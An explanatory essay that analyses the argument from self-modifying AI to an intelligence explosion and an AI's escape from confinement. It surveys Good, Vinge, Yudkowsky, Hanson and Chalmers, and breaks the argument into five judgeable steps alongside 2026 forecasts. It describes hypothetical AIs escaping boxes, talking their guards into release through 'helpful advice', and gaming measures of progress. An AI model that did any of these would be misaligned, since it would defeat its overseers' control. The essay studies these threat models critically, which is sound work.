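# The argument from self-modifying AI to an intelligence explosion and an AI's escape from confinement

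## What the argument claims and where it comes from

The argument from self-modifying AI to an intelligence explosion runs roughly as follows. If civilization lasts long enough, somebody will make a program with human-level intelligence that can change its own design. The program will use this ability to improve itself until it is far more intelligent than any person. By then its makers will no longer be able to predict what it does. They may have confined it, for example to a computer with no network connection, but it could try to escape, and guards who cannot predict its actions would have difficulty stopping it.

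Each of these claims assumes the earlier ones. For example, whether a superhuman program could get past its guards matters only if somebody builds one first. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and one of its most compact versions comes from a 2011 comment thread.

### The terms

*Human-level AI* is an AI that can do roughly the intellectual work a capable person can, including AI research. The rest of the argument depends on the AI being able to do the work of the people who built it.

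An AI *self-modifies* when it rewrites its own code, changes its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a neural network behaves), alters the software around it, or trains its successor. An AI that trains a better AI counts as self-modifying even if it doesn't change itself.

A program can modify itself without setting off further improvements, for example by tuning one of its settings and then stopping. In *recursive self-improvement*, each improvement helps to produce the next. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe machines that have made themselves smarter and so "spot still further opportunities for improvement". An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement that speeds up, so that AI goes from human-level to far beyond it in a short time. Recursive self-improvement could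 also happen without an explosion, if each improvement took longer to arrive than the last. An explosion would end in what is usually called *superintelligence*, an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field.

*Confinement* is any arrangement meant to limit what an AI can reach or affect. The usual term in older discussions is "box". An AI *escapes* when it acts outside the systems that confine it, and the escape is *lasting* if its makers cannot reverse it. For example, an AI has escaped, but not lastingly, if it reaches the internet for an afternoon before an engineer cuts the connection and undoes what it did.

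Each claim in the chain rests on the ones before it, so judging the chain also requires *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. It is written P(B|A) and read as "the probability of B given A". For example, a commuter records 100 mornings. It rained on 30 of them, and the bus was late on 15 of those 30. It was also late on 7 of the 70 dry mornings. The probability of a late bus is therefore 22 out of 100, or 0.22, while the probability of a late bus given rain is 15 out of 30, or 0.5. Someone who thinks rain is unlikely tomorrow can still accept the 0.5. Similarly, a person who doubts that anyone will build human-level AI this century can still think it very likely that such an AI, once built, would improve itself.

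### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Alan Turing outlined the argument in 1951. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes his expectation that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. In his timeline, Muehlhauser credits the more specific mechanism to the statistician I. J. Good, who described it in 1959 and named it an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

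*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which uses the term "intelligence explosion", is largely an attempt at a theory of how brains think. Later writers remember it for three sentences, which *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) quotes in full. Good first defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argues, such a machine would also be better than people at designing machines and could produce successors superior to itself. Good had no doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concludes that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to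 keep it under control".

Good's reasoning starts with a machine that already far surpasses everyone at everything, whereas the chain starts with an AI at the human level, which has to improve from there. In these sentences, only the proviso about docility addresses the danger, and Good looked to the machine itself for instructions on controlling it. He was also hopeful about the project. His abstract opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess about the later ones, which other machines would design: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" That remark is an early form of the claim that the makers would lose the ability to predict what they had made.

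Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

### Vinge on the runaway and the prisoner

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, took up Good's passage at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge thought Good had seen the essential point about the runaway but had not pursued its worst consequences. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

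In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technology to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had been making such forecasts for decades, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast mostly on the steady growth of computer hardware, but allowed for several routes, including networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He argued that progress would speed up once a greater-than-human intelligence was driving it, and that this progress would include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He compared the change to the step from animals, which mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, to humans, who can try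 out possibilities in their heads.

Vinge also considered how all this might fail to happen. Machines might be unable to think at all, as Roger Penrose and John Searle had argued. Or single neurons might compute far more than most researchers supposed, in which case the hardware of 1993 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, Vinge expected that hardware growth would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work, and that nothing would ever "wake up".

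Vinge was responding to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman devices with rules or physical barriers and examine their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Vinge also thought that building rules into the machine's mind strict enough to be safe would make it plainly less able than machines without them, and that competition would favor the unrestricted machines.

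The prisoner in this story differs from humans only in speed, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He distinguished this from "strong superhumanity", which means a different kind of mind. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong form, since a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 and 2011

In 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the idea at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. The central question was whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, which the two called going "foom". In November 2008 Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool,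 which plans to improve a set of tools that improve one another, and to keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an innovation on the order of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011, at a private event of the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* records Yudkowsky's side and was posted on LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI where much of the early discussion took place. Yudkowsky described a "brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he admitted to having stolen. In this scenario, a small team adds some deep insights of its own to the published ones, works on them for a while, and builds an AI "smart enough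 to reprogram itself", which leads to an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky thought intelligence could rise far above the human level. He told the audience that the brain is "a completely crap design", citing the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people must choose which cards to turn over to check a simple rule, and most choose wrongly. He also argued from speed. A machine that did what a brain does a million times faster, the same factor Vinge had used, would get through a year of thinking in about 31 seconds. It could also keep improving its own mind, while humans could not modify their brains.

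The motion made the narrower claim that first movers in an intelligence explosion will "quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world" than the first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against, mainly because he thought it unlikely that one team could find an innovation powerful enough to put it so far ahead of everyone else. The audience favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson reported these figures in the post that opens another LessWrong thread, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*. He put "won" in quotation marks because, he said, contrarians usually gain votes in such debates. Twenty fewer people voted the second time. One participant in the thread said that, according to the recording of the debate, this was because more listeners were undecided.

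Even a clear result would have settled little about the chain of argument, because the motion presupposes an intelligence explosion and is about who would profit from it.

### Four claims in a comment thread

The short version of the argument turned up in the discussion under Hanson's post. A critic with the screen name XiXiDu, Alexander Kruel, had written that Hanson only needed to show it was unreasonable to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI above 5%, and that in Kruel's view Hanson had managed it. Another commenter answered by pointing to a "minimalist account" of Yudkowsky's case, which this commenter had posted some time before. It consists of four claims:

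- Claim A: if people survive long enough, they will find a way to write a self-modifying program that has human-level intelligence or can develop it. The known flaws of human minds leave such a program room to exceed them.
- Claim B: given A, the program would improve itself until people could no longer predict its actions in any detail.
- Claim C: the program could escape from any box people put it in, with the possible exception of certain forms of encryption.
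- Claim D: it could wipe out humanity if it "wanted" to.

The commenter mentioned self-modification in claim A only because they had seen writers overlook it, and believed the ability comes with human-level intelligence anyway. The commenter gave little weight to the exception in claim C because they saw no credible way for people to keep every self-modifying AI sufficiently encrypted forever.

The commenter held that, on the evidence, each claim was "easily" more likely than not to be true, and that claim A on its own had a probability close to 1. The commenter used these figures to argue that the total risk exceeded Kruel's 5%. The case hardly depended on the speed of the explosion. A slow one would have the same outcome unless somebody stopped it, and somebody would have to do so every time anyone built a dangerous AI that could modify itself.

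Almost all of this was challenged. One participant thought the whole dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about claim A, because Hanson expected people to copy human brains into software and run trillions of the copies, while Yudkowsky expected a single AI. The commenter replied that claim A covered such copies too, so Hanson must disagree with B or D. The participant answered that, if so, the wording of B, C and D was misleading, since all three refer to one AI.

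Kruel took the claims one by one. He granted that a program could in principle improve itself to the human level, but asked whether it could do so with limited resources. Humans can learn, he argued, but that is far from raising one's own intelligence to a higher level unaided, and many people cannot even cope with the complexity of a worm's brain. He was also not sure that human flaws left easy room for improvement. These flaws may be hard to change because a mind has to trade flexibility against efficiency and stable goals. He rejected claim B outright because he did not believe that intelligence could be applied to itself efficiently. He accepted claim C, noting that even human prisoners can talk their guards into letting them out.

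Kruel and the commenter disagreed about the word "wanted" in claim D. Kruel argued that an AI tasked with computing as many digits of pi as possible would not necessarily care about seizing the universe to compute them faster, and he expected most designs with simple goals to do very little. The commenter thought other people would take such a system and combine it with more dangerous goals.

The commenter had also asked Kruel to argue against the four claims without tying them to "a more specific storyline". Kruel answered that the claims already contained such a storyline, hidden by their vagueness. Anyone who defined a notion like recursive self-improvement precisely enough to support a threat to humanity, he said, would find the argument "strongly conjunctive", meaning that many separate things would all have to be true.

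## Writing the argument as steps that can be judged

Kruel's complaint about vagueness was fair, and other readers shared it. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that the argument had always seemed to him to be "skipping important steps". Yudkowsky's organization was then called the Singularity Institute. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) thought the institute's argument made sense if one accepted its premises, which he didn't.

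Numbering the claims in an argument makes it easier to see where people disagree. On Econlib in 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan went through a list of Yudkowsky's claims and wrote "Agree" under one and "Disagree, at least in spirit" under the next, which concerned rapid gains in capability. Anyone who wants to change Caplan's mind can start with that second claim.

A *premise* is a single statement that can be true or false. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. To turn prose into premises, one can split any sentence that a sensible person might accept only part of. For example, "the program will improve itself until it is far more intelligent than any person" contains at least three claims: that the program can improve itself, that it does so, and that the improvements continue for long enough. A person could accept the first two and deny the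 last, so they should be separate premises. There is no benefit in separating two statements if one implies the other.

### Chalmers's three premises

The best-known formal version comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for an artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

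- Equivalence: before long, absent defeaters, AI will exist.
- Extension: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
- Amplification: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.

It follows that AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

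Each premise has its own supporting argument. For equivalence, Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation, simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce roughly how its owner behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. John Searle and Ned Block had argued that such an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behavior. Measuring it this way also suits an argument about escape, because a guard has to deal with what the AI does, whether or not it is conscious.

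To support the extension premise, he argues that people will probably build AI by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programming looks like such a method because, as LessWrong's *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence* puts it, all known software seems improvable. The amplification premise depends on a "proportionality thesis", which is roughly that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

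In 2012 a journal published 26 responses to the paper, and Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He had set the argument out formally so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to be clear about which premise they rejected. He called this "partially successful". By his count, about seven of the respondents were wholehearted skeptics, and three of them addressed the arguments in detail.

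One of the three, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of ever-smaller increases can reach a limit. If the first machine improves on its makers by 10 points and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never reaches 20. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each generation must exceed the last by at least some fixed amount. This answers the objection to the argument's form, but a reader who finds shrinking gains plausible can still doubt that the next generation, so defined, will ever exist. Chalmers accepts that one can question the premise in this way.

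### Whether Chalmers defined his terms

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument at the City University of New York and reviewed the talk for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He complained mainly that Chalmers "consistently refused to define" AI, AI+ and AI++. He added that Chalmers gave no reasons for the premises, and that the clause about defeaters reduced the argument to the claim that something is true unless something proves it isn't.

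Even if these criticisms were fair to the talk, most do not apply to the paper. The paper thanks a CUNY audience, so it probably came later. It defines all three terms before using them and argues for each premise. Pigliucci also accused Chalmers of extrapolating from computing power, but in the paper Chalmers calls hardware trends a poor guide because the main bottleneck is software.

A weaker form of the complaint still holds. The three definitions rank systems, but AI++ also depends on the size of a gap, and nobody has a scale for comparing the gap between a mouse and Einstein with the gap between Einstein and a machine. Chalmers openly assumes, for simplicity, that some measure assigns a value to any system. When Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devised would be too human-centered, Chalmers replied that it would at least capture something people care about. That is a good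 reason to consider the conclusion important, but it doesn't help determine whether a machine has reached AI++. In practice, it is probably better to ask about specific tasks, such as whether the AI outperforms the best human teams at research, persuasion and breaking into computers.

The paper also partly answers the complaint about defeaters. Chalmers points out that he does not count everything that would prevent an intelligence explosion as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. For example, if machines turned out to be bad at designing machines, the amplification premise would be false. But he admits that the line between a defeater and a false premise is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could count as either. This matters because a shortage of resources is one of the most likely reasons an explosion would fail. Suppose each new generation of AI needed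 ten times as many chips as the last, and the factories couldn't keep up. A critic would say that the premise had failed, while a defender could say that the premise was true but a defeater had prevented the explosion.

The "absent defeaters" clause also limits how the conclusion can be used. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that humanity might destroy itself first through disease, environmental damage or weapons, and Chalmers answered that he was happy enough with the conclusion that superintelligence will come absent defeaters. Anyone who wants to know how likely superintelligence is still has to estimate the chance of a war, a ban or a loss of interest.

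### Three versions from 2012

Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the Singularity Institute, organized their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) around three claims. First, there is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100. Second, if they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. Third, an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

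These claims are about chances, so they are modest but hard to prove wrong. Even if 2100 arrives without human-level AI, there may still have been a substantial chance of it. Muehlhauser had posted part of a draft under the screen name lukeprog, as *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (2011). It began with the claim that humans "may create" human-level AI in this century, and a commenter objected, "This sentence says so little." A number would be more informative, because a person who puts the chance at 70% and another who puts it at 15% could both agree that humans may do it, and perhaps even that the chance is substantial.

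Muehlhauser and Salamon's claims go straight from an uncontrolled explosion to its consequences, without a separate claim about whether anyone could confine the AI. The LessWrong user utilitymonster supplied one in *What is the best compact formalization of the argument for AI risk* (2012), a post that set out the Singularity Institute's case in ten lines, seven of them premises and three of them conclusions. In outline:

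- Lines 1 to 5: at some point the most powerful AI will rise very swiftly from a harmless level to superintelligence. It will maximize a goal function, meaning that it will act so as to score as highly as possible on some fixed measure. Such an AI will gain a decisive advantage unless people use adequate controls. They will not use adequate controls, so it will gain one.
- Lines 6 to 10: if an AI with a decisive advantage lacks goals that stably align with human ones, civilization will be ruined. The AI will lack them unless the first team to build it prepares adequately. The first team will fail to prepare, so civilization will be ruined.

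The conclusions follow from the premises. The fourth line, about controls, matters most for an argument about escape. Its author explained it as "Won't box/boxing won't work", which combines two different failures. Either nobody tries to confine the AI, perhaps because a confined AI earns less money, or people build the best confinement they can and the AI gets through it. These should be separate premises, because evidence about how companies behave bears on the first and evidence about computer security bears mostly on the second.

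The post asked readers which premises seemed weakest. One commenter was least confident about the swift rise, the goal function and the failure of controls. Another was most confident that controls and preparations would fail, and compared the task to making a server unhackable the first time anyone runs it. Because the argument was set out in lines, it was clear that the two disagreed completely about the fourth. A third commenter objected to the swift rise, arguing that a unified society could slow development if people wanted it to.

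Kruel wrote his own list in reply, posting as XiXiDu. It covers only the explosion. He argued that for an AI to go "foom", all of the following must be true:

- P1: fast recursive self-improvement is logically possible.
- P2: it is physically possible.
- P3: it is economically feasible.
- P4: it is the default outcome of creating a generally intelligent AI.
- P5: people will develop such an AI quickly.

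The list helps sort objections by kind. Kruel's example for P3 is an antimatter bomb, which is physically possible. By his figures, half a gram of antimatter would match the Hiroshima bomb but would take two billion years to produce. Self-improvement might likewise be allowed by mathematics and physics but require more time or resources than anyone has.

The list has serious faults as a set of separate requirements, however, and commenters pointed out most of them. Whatever is affordable is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible, so P3 implies P2, which implies P1. P4 and P5 aren't necessary, because an explosion could happen without being the default outcome, and it could happen in a thousand years, after very slow development. These faults matter because Kruel equated the probability of an explosion with the probability that all five premises are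 true.

Kruel also described the self-improvement in P1 to P3 as "Fast, and therefore dangerous". The "therefore" relies on an unstated argument that speed brings danger, which a reader could dispute while accepting everything else. Under P3, the premise about cost, he argued that an AI able to foresee the effects of its own modifications would be using methods its makers could use too, so they would notice a plan to take over. That may be right, but it concerns prediction rather than cost and should be a separate premise.

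### Choosing the wording

Small changes of wording, such as adding a deadline, can move a premise from nearly certain to doubtful. Claim A in the 2011 version, which its author thought nearly certain, has no deadline. Chalmers allows centuries, Muehlhauser and Salamon stop at 2100, and Nielsen allows 100 years in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*

Leaving out a deadline lets readers judge whether machines could improve themselves separately from when they might do so. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, a date he later stopped endorsing. Those failures count against the dates much more than against the idea that machines could one day improve themselves. But waiting can never refute a claim with no deadline, and nobody can plan around it.

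As time passes without the predicted event, a claim with no deadline can become less likely while a claim about the coming decade becomes more likely. *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), a LessWrong thread, opens with the question of whether people should at some point begin to lower their estimates if no takeoff has occurred. One commenter compared the situation to searching for something that may not be there. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that human-level AI will arrive in each of the next eight decades, and a 20% chance that it never will. If four decades pass without it, 60 of the original 100 percentage points remain. The probability that it ever arrives has then fallen from 80% to 40/60, or about 67%, and the probability that it arrives in the next decade has risen from 10% to 10/60, or about 17%.

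Another choice is whether to estimate the chance of escape for one particular AI or for any AI that anyone ever builds. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the person who made the four claims wanted to count the cumulative chance over every dangerous AI, since failing to stop just one might be enough. If fifty AIs each had a 2% chance of escaping, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one escape would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. In reality the chances would not be independent. Fifty copies of the same model behind the same kind of barrier would tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure could be much closer to 2%.

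If any AI counts at each step, the steps could also be true of different AIs. One AI might become superintelligent and another might escape a test environment, without any superintelligent AI having escaped. The argument needs every step to be about the same AI or its successors.

The 2011 wording has a larger gap because it lacks a premise about what the AI would do. Under claim C, the AI could escape from any box, and under claim D, it could wipe out humanity if it "wanted" to. Together with claims A and B, these describe an unpredictable machine with dangerous abilities, but they don't imply that it will escape. Similarly, a locksmith could get into most of the houses on a street, but the neighbors don't worry because they don't expect the locksmith to try.

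There are still reasons to prefer "could". People can test an ability more easily than a motive, and an engineer designing a barrier should probably assume that whatever is behind it will try to get out. Chalmers suggests a way to get from "could" to "will", which is that someone who has the capacity to do a thing will do it, given sufficient motivation and reasonably favorable circumstances. In the 2010 argument, he lists lack of motivation among the defeaters. In the ten-line version, the premise that the AI maximizes a goal function partly supplies this motivation, but an AI could maximize something without needing to leave, so it is clearer to state that the AI tries to escape.

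The phrase "any box" has a different problem, which is that it claims too much. One box that held would refute claim C as worded, so its author had to make an exception for some forms of encryption. But the argument requires only that the box the AI's makers actually use fails, and they might use a poor one.

The last choice is what to treat as doing the improving. Good and the 2011 claims both describe a machine or program that improves machines. In a real laboratory, the thing that improves is a whole research system of people, AI tools, chips and money. Counting the whole system is more realistic, and it avoids an argument about whether a model that trains its successor is "the same" AI. But if the system includes people, it's hard to say where it ends. Hanson told Chalmers that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce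 AI++ levels of intelligence on their own. Chalmers's answer, which works only because the premises have time limits, was that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade. That makes 90 points in 300 years, enough for AI+ at best.

A reasonable compromise is to let people supply the chips, electricity and permission, but require the AI to do the research. If AI speeds up human researchers who still do an essential part of the work, that doesn't yet meet the requirement, though it is evidence about whether an explosion would follow.

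### The five-step version

With those choices made, the argument becomes a chain of five steps, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. By a stated date, somebody makes an AI of human-level intelligence that can change its own design or build its successor.
2. That AI or its successors improve themselves to far above human intelligence, in an intelligence explosion.
3. Its makers can no longer predict its actions well enough to rule out an escape.
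4. It tries to get out of its confinement.
5. The attempt succeeds, and the escape is lasting.

Step 1 is claim A with a date added. Steps 2 and 3 split claim B in two, because a person can easily believe one part without the other. Step 3 also replaces the words "in any detail", because being unable to predict behavior in detail is no cause for alarm. Nobody can predict in detail what a colleague will do this afternoon. Step 4 adds the missing premise, and step 5 is a narrower version of claim C.

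The clearest evidence for step 1 would be an AI that does the whole job of an AI researcher, from choosing the problem to training a better model, without human help. If no such AI exists by the stated date, the step is false. Before then, the best evidence against it would be an essential part of the job on which AI stopped improving for years despite more money and computing power. A war or a lasting ban would also count against it, since the steps make no exception for such events.

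Nobody can observe step 2 directly until step 1 has happened. After that, the evidence would favor step 2 if each generation of AI arrived sooner than the one before, with gains at least as large, while the supply of chips stayed roughly constant. The evidence would count against it if the gains shrank even with AI doing all the research, as McDermott suggested they might. Anyone who judges this step should also put a number on "a short time", because an explosion within two years is less probable than one within the several decades Chalmers allows.

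The evidence for step 3 is how well the makers can forecast the AI's behavior. They could write down what they expect it to do in new situations, especially ones where it could escape, and then compare this with what it does. If the forecasts get worse as the AI gets more capable, that supports the step. If the makers learn to inspect the AI's workings and their forecasts stay accurate through several large jumps in ability, that counts against it.

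An AI that tries to reach systems outside its confinement without being told to is evidence for step 4, and one that repeatedly passes up chances it believes are real is evidence against it. Good behavior is much weaker evidence if the AI suspects a test. Attempts by today's AIs are relevant, but step 4 concerns an AI that has already been through step 2, and its goals and opportunities may be quite different.

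If the makers reverse an escape, step 5 is still false. The escape is evidence that the confinement was weak, but also that the makers were able to recover. The step would be true if they tried everything they could and the AI went on acting outside their control. Confinement that held against a determined and very capable attacker would be evidence against the step. An unnoticed escape is hard to classify, because the makers haven't reversed it but perhaps could. Since escapes can go unnoticed, the absence of known lasting escapes is slightly weaker evidence against the step than it seems.

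The chain stops before claim D, that the AI could wipe out humanity. What an escaped AI could do to people, and whether it would, are separate questions with their own evidence. Kruel doubted that intelligence alone would be enough. He imagined sending a hundred world-renowned scientists and military strategists back in time to conquer the Roman Empire, and thought that even with machine guns they would run out of ammunition while the Romans adapted. A commenter replied, "Imagine a group of 530 Spaniards", presumably meaning Cortés's expedition against the Aztecs. Someone could agree with Kruel and still accept all five steps.

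Someone can also reject the chain and still expect a disaster. A commenter on *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* noted that AI can be a risk without recursive self-improvement. An AI might also do great harm from inside its confinement, through advice that people follow, or after its owners deliberately let it out. The probability of a catastrophe could therefore be higher or lower than the probability of all five steps.

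## Step 1: human-level AI that can modify itself

Step 1 includes a date for human-level AI and the claim that this AI can improve its own design or build a better successor. The evidence on the date is mostly forecasts, while the evidence on self-improvement comes from a few working systems and some older arguments.

### When human-level AI might arrive

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey about artificial general intelligence that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The panel consisted of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction). The survey's demanding definition requires an AI that is commercially available and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional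 on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such an AI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047. Because these dates assume that the AI arrives at all, a reader who wants the overall chance by 2050 should multiply 0.8 by 0.5, which gives about 40%. The chance by 2039 is about 20%. (Multiplying medians like this is only approximate.)

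Other forecasters expect something similar much sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

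Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The panel's definition covers every desk job, so one job that is hard to automate could delay meeting it for years, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher has to be good at only one job. But the two groups also disagree about how soon comparable AI will arrive. AI that can do all white-collar work is close to what the panel had in mind, and the panel's figures imply a chance well below 20% that it arrives before 2028.

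The panel also answered before a busy summer for AI, and there is some evidence that it was too cautious even then. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing organization METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure. This is little evidence about 2050, but it is a reason to trust the panel less about the next few years.

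The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed position during those months. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In about three years, it had gone from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits this kind of ability even better, because mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, while an AI lab mostly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, which it can find out by trying.

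One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that the difficult part is choosing what to measure, because an AI can raise its score on most measures without getting better at what people care about. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answered with some measures that would be hard to cheat, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Predicting unseen text is a good test of one stage of training. The video-game test would probably lose its value once labs began training models to pass it, so Wu's objection still partly holds.

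In the same reply, Patel granted that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. Patel says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit Patel's videos. Patel expects skill at AI research to come first and to produce the broader abilities within about a year. On this view, an AI could be ready to improve AI before it reaches general human-level ability. Since the argument depends mainly on the AI's ability to do research, forecasts of when AI can do AI research are a better guide to step 1 than forecasts of when it can do every office job.

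Some forecasts cover steps 1 and 2 together. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to a summary by Patel that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. These figures set a minimum for the probability of step 1, because an explosion needs an AI to start it, though Christiano's does so only if such a superintelligence would have to come from an explosion. Erdil, for example, must give step 1 at least about a 20% chance of happening before 2029 to be consistent,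 even though his median date for full automation is 2040.

All these forecasts change quickly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One reason for the changes is that Kokotajlo and his coauthors had been extrapolating the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, but nobody knows how long those tasks must be before AI can replace an engineer (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend will steepen, so the same data can give very different dates.

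Forecasters also tend to revise their timelines together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* tracks a group of public forecasters. Only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. They were presumably reacting to the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A forecaster who expects to move to an earlier date again next quarter should already make that change today.

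Informed estimates of the probability that step 1 happens by the end of 2030 range from under 20% to well over 50%. The higher estimates deserve more weight, because the low ones use a stricter definition than the argument needs and rely on evidence from before the summer of 2026. But the AI Futures Project's and Christiano's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Step 1 doesn't assume this, so their forecasts need to be lowered to account for the chance of a serious slowdown.

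### What an AI can change about itself

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorted self-modifying programs by how much their changes achieve. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code only to hide from antivirus software, without getting better at anything. Other programs tune themselves, such as a genetic algorithm that tries many variations of its settings and keeps those that score best on a fixed measure. This can help a good deal, but the underlying method stays the same. Only recursive self-improvement replaces the method itself, and it does so repeatedly. Yampolskiy knew of no working example at the time.

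Yampolskiy didn't count extra hardware as self-improvement. A program that buys more memory runs better but doesn't get better at improving itself, though designing a faster kind of memory would count. He also distinguished direct self-improvement, in which the system makes all the changes, from indirect self-improvement, in which people and programs work together. Most AI development in 2026 is still indirect, although AI does a growing share of it.

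In 2010, people discussing self-improvement on LessWrong mostly imagined an AI written as ordinary code, which it could read and edit far more easily than a person can rewire neurons. Today's leading systems are large language models, which consist of a fairly short program and billions of weights that nobody can read like code. Such an AI can tune its settings or rewrite the ordinary software around the model, such as the tools it uses to search and edit files, but to change the model itself, it has to retrain the model or train a successor.

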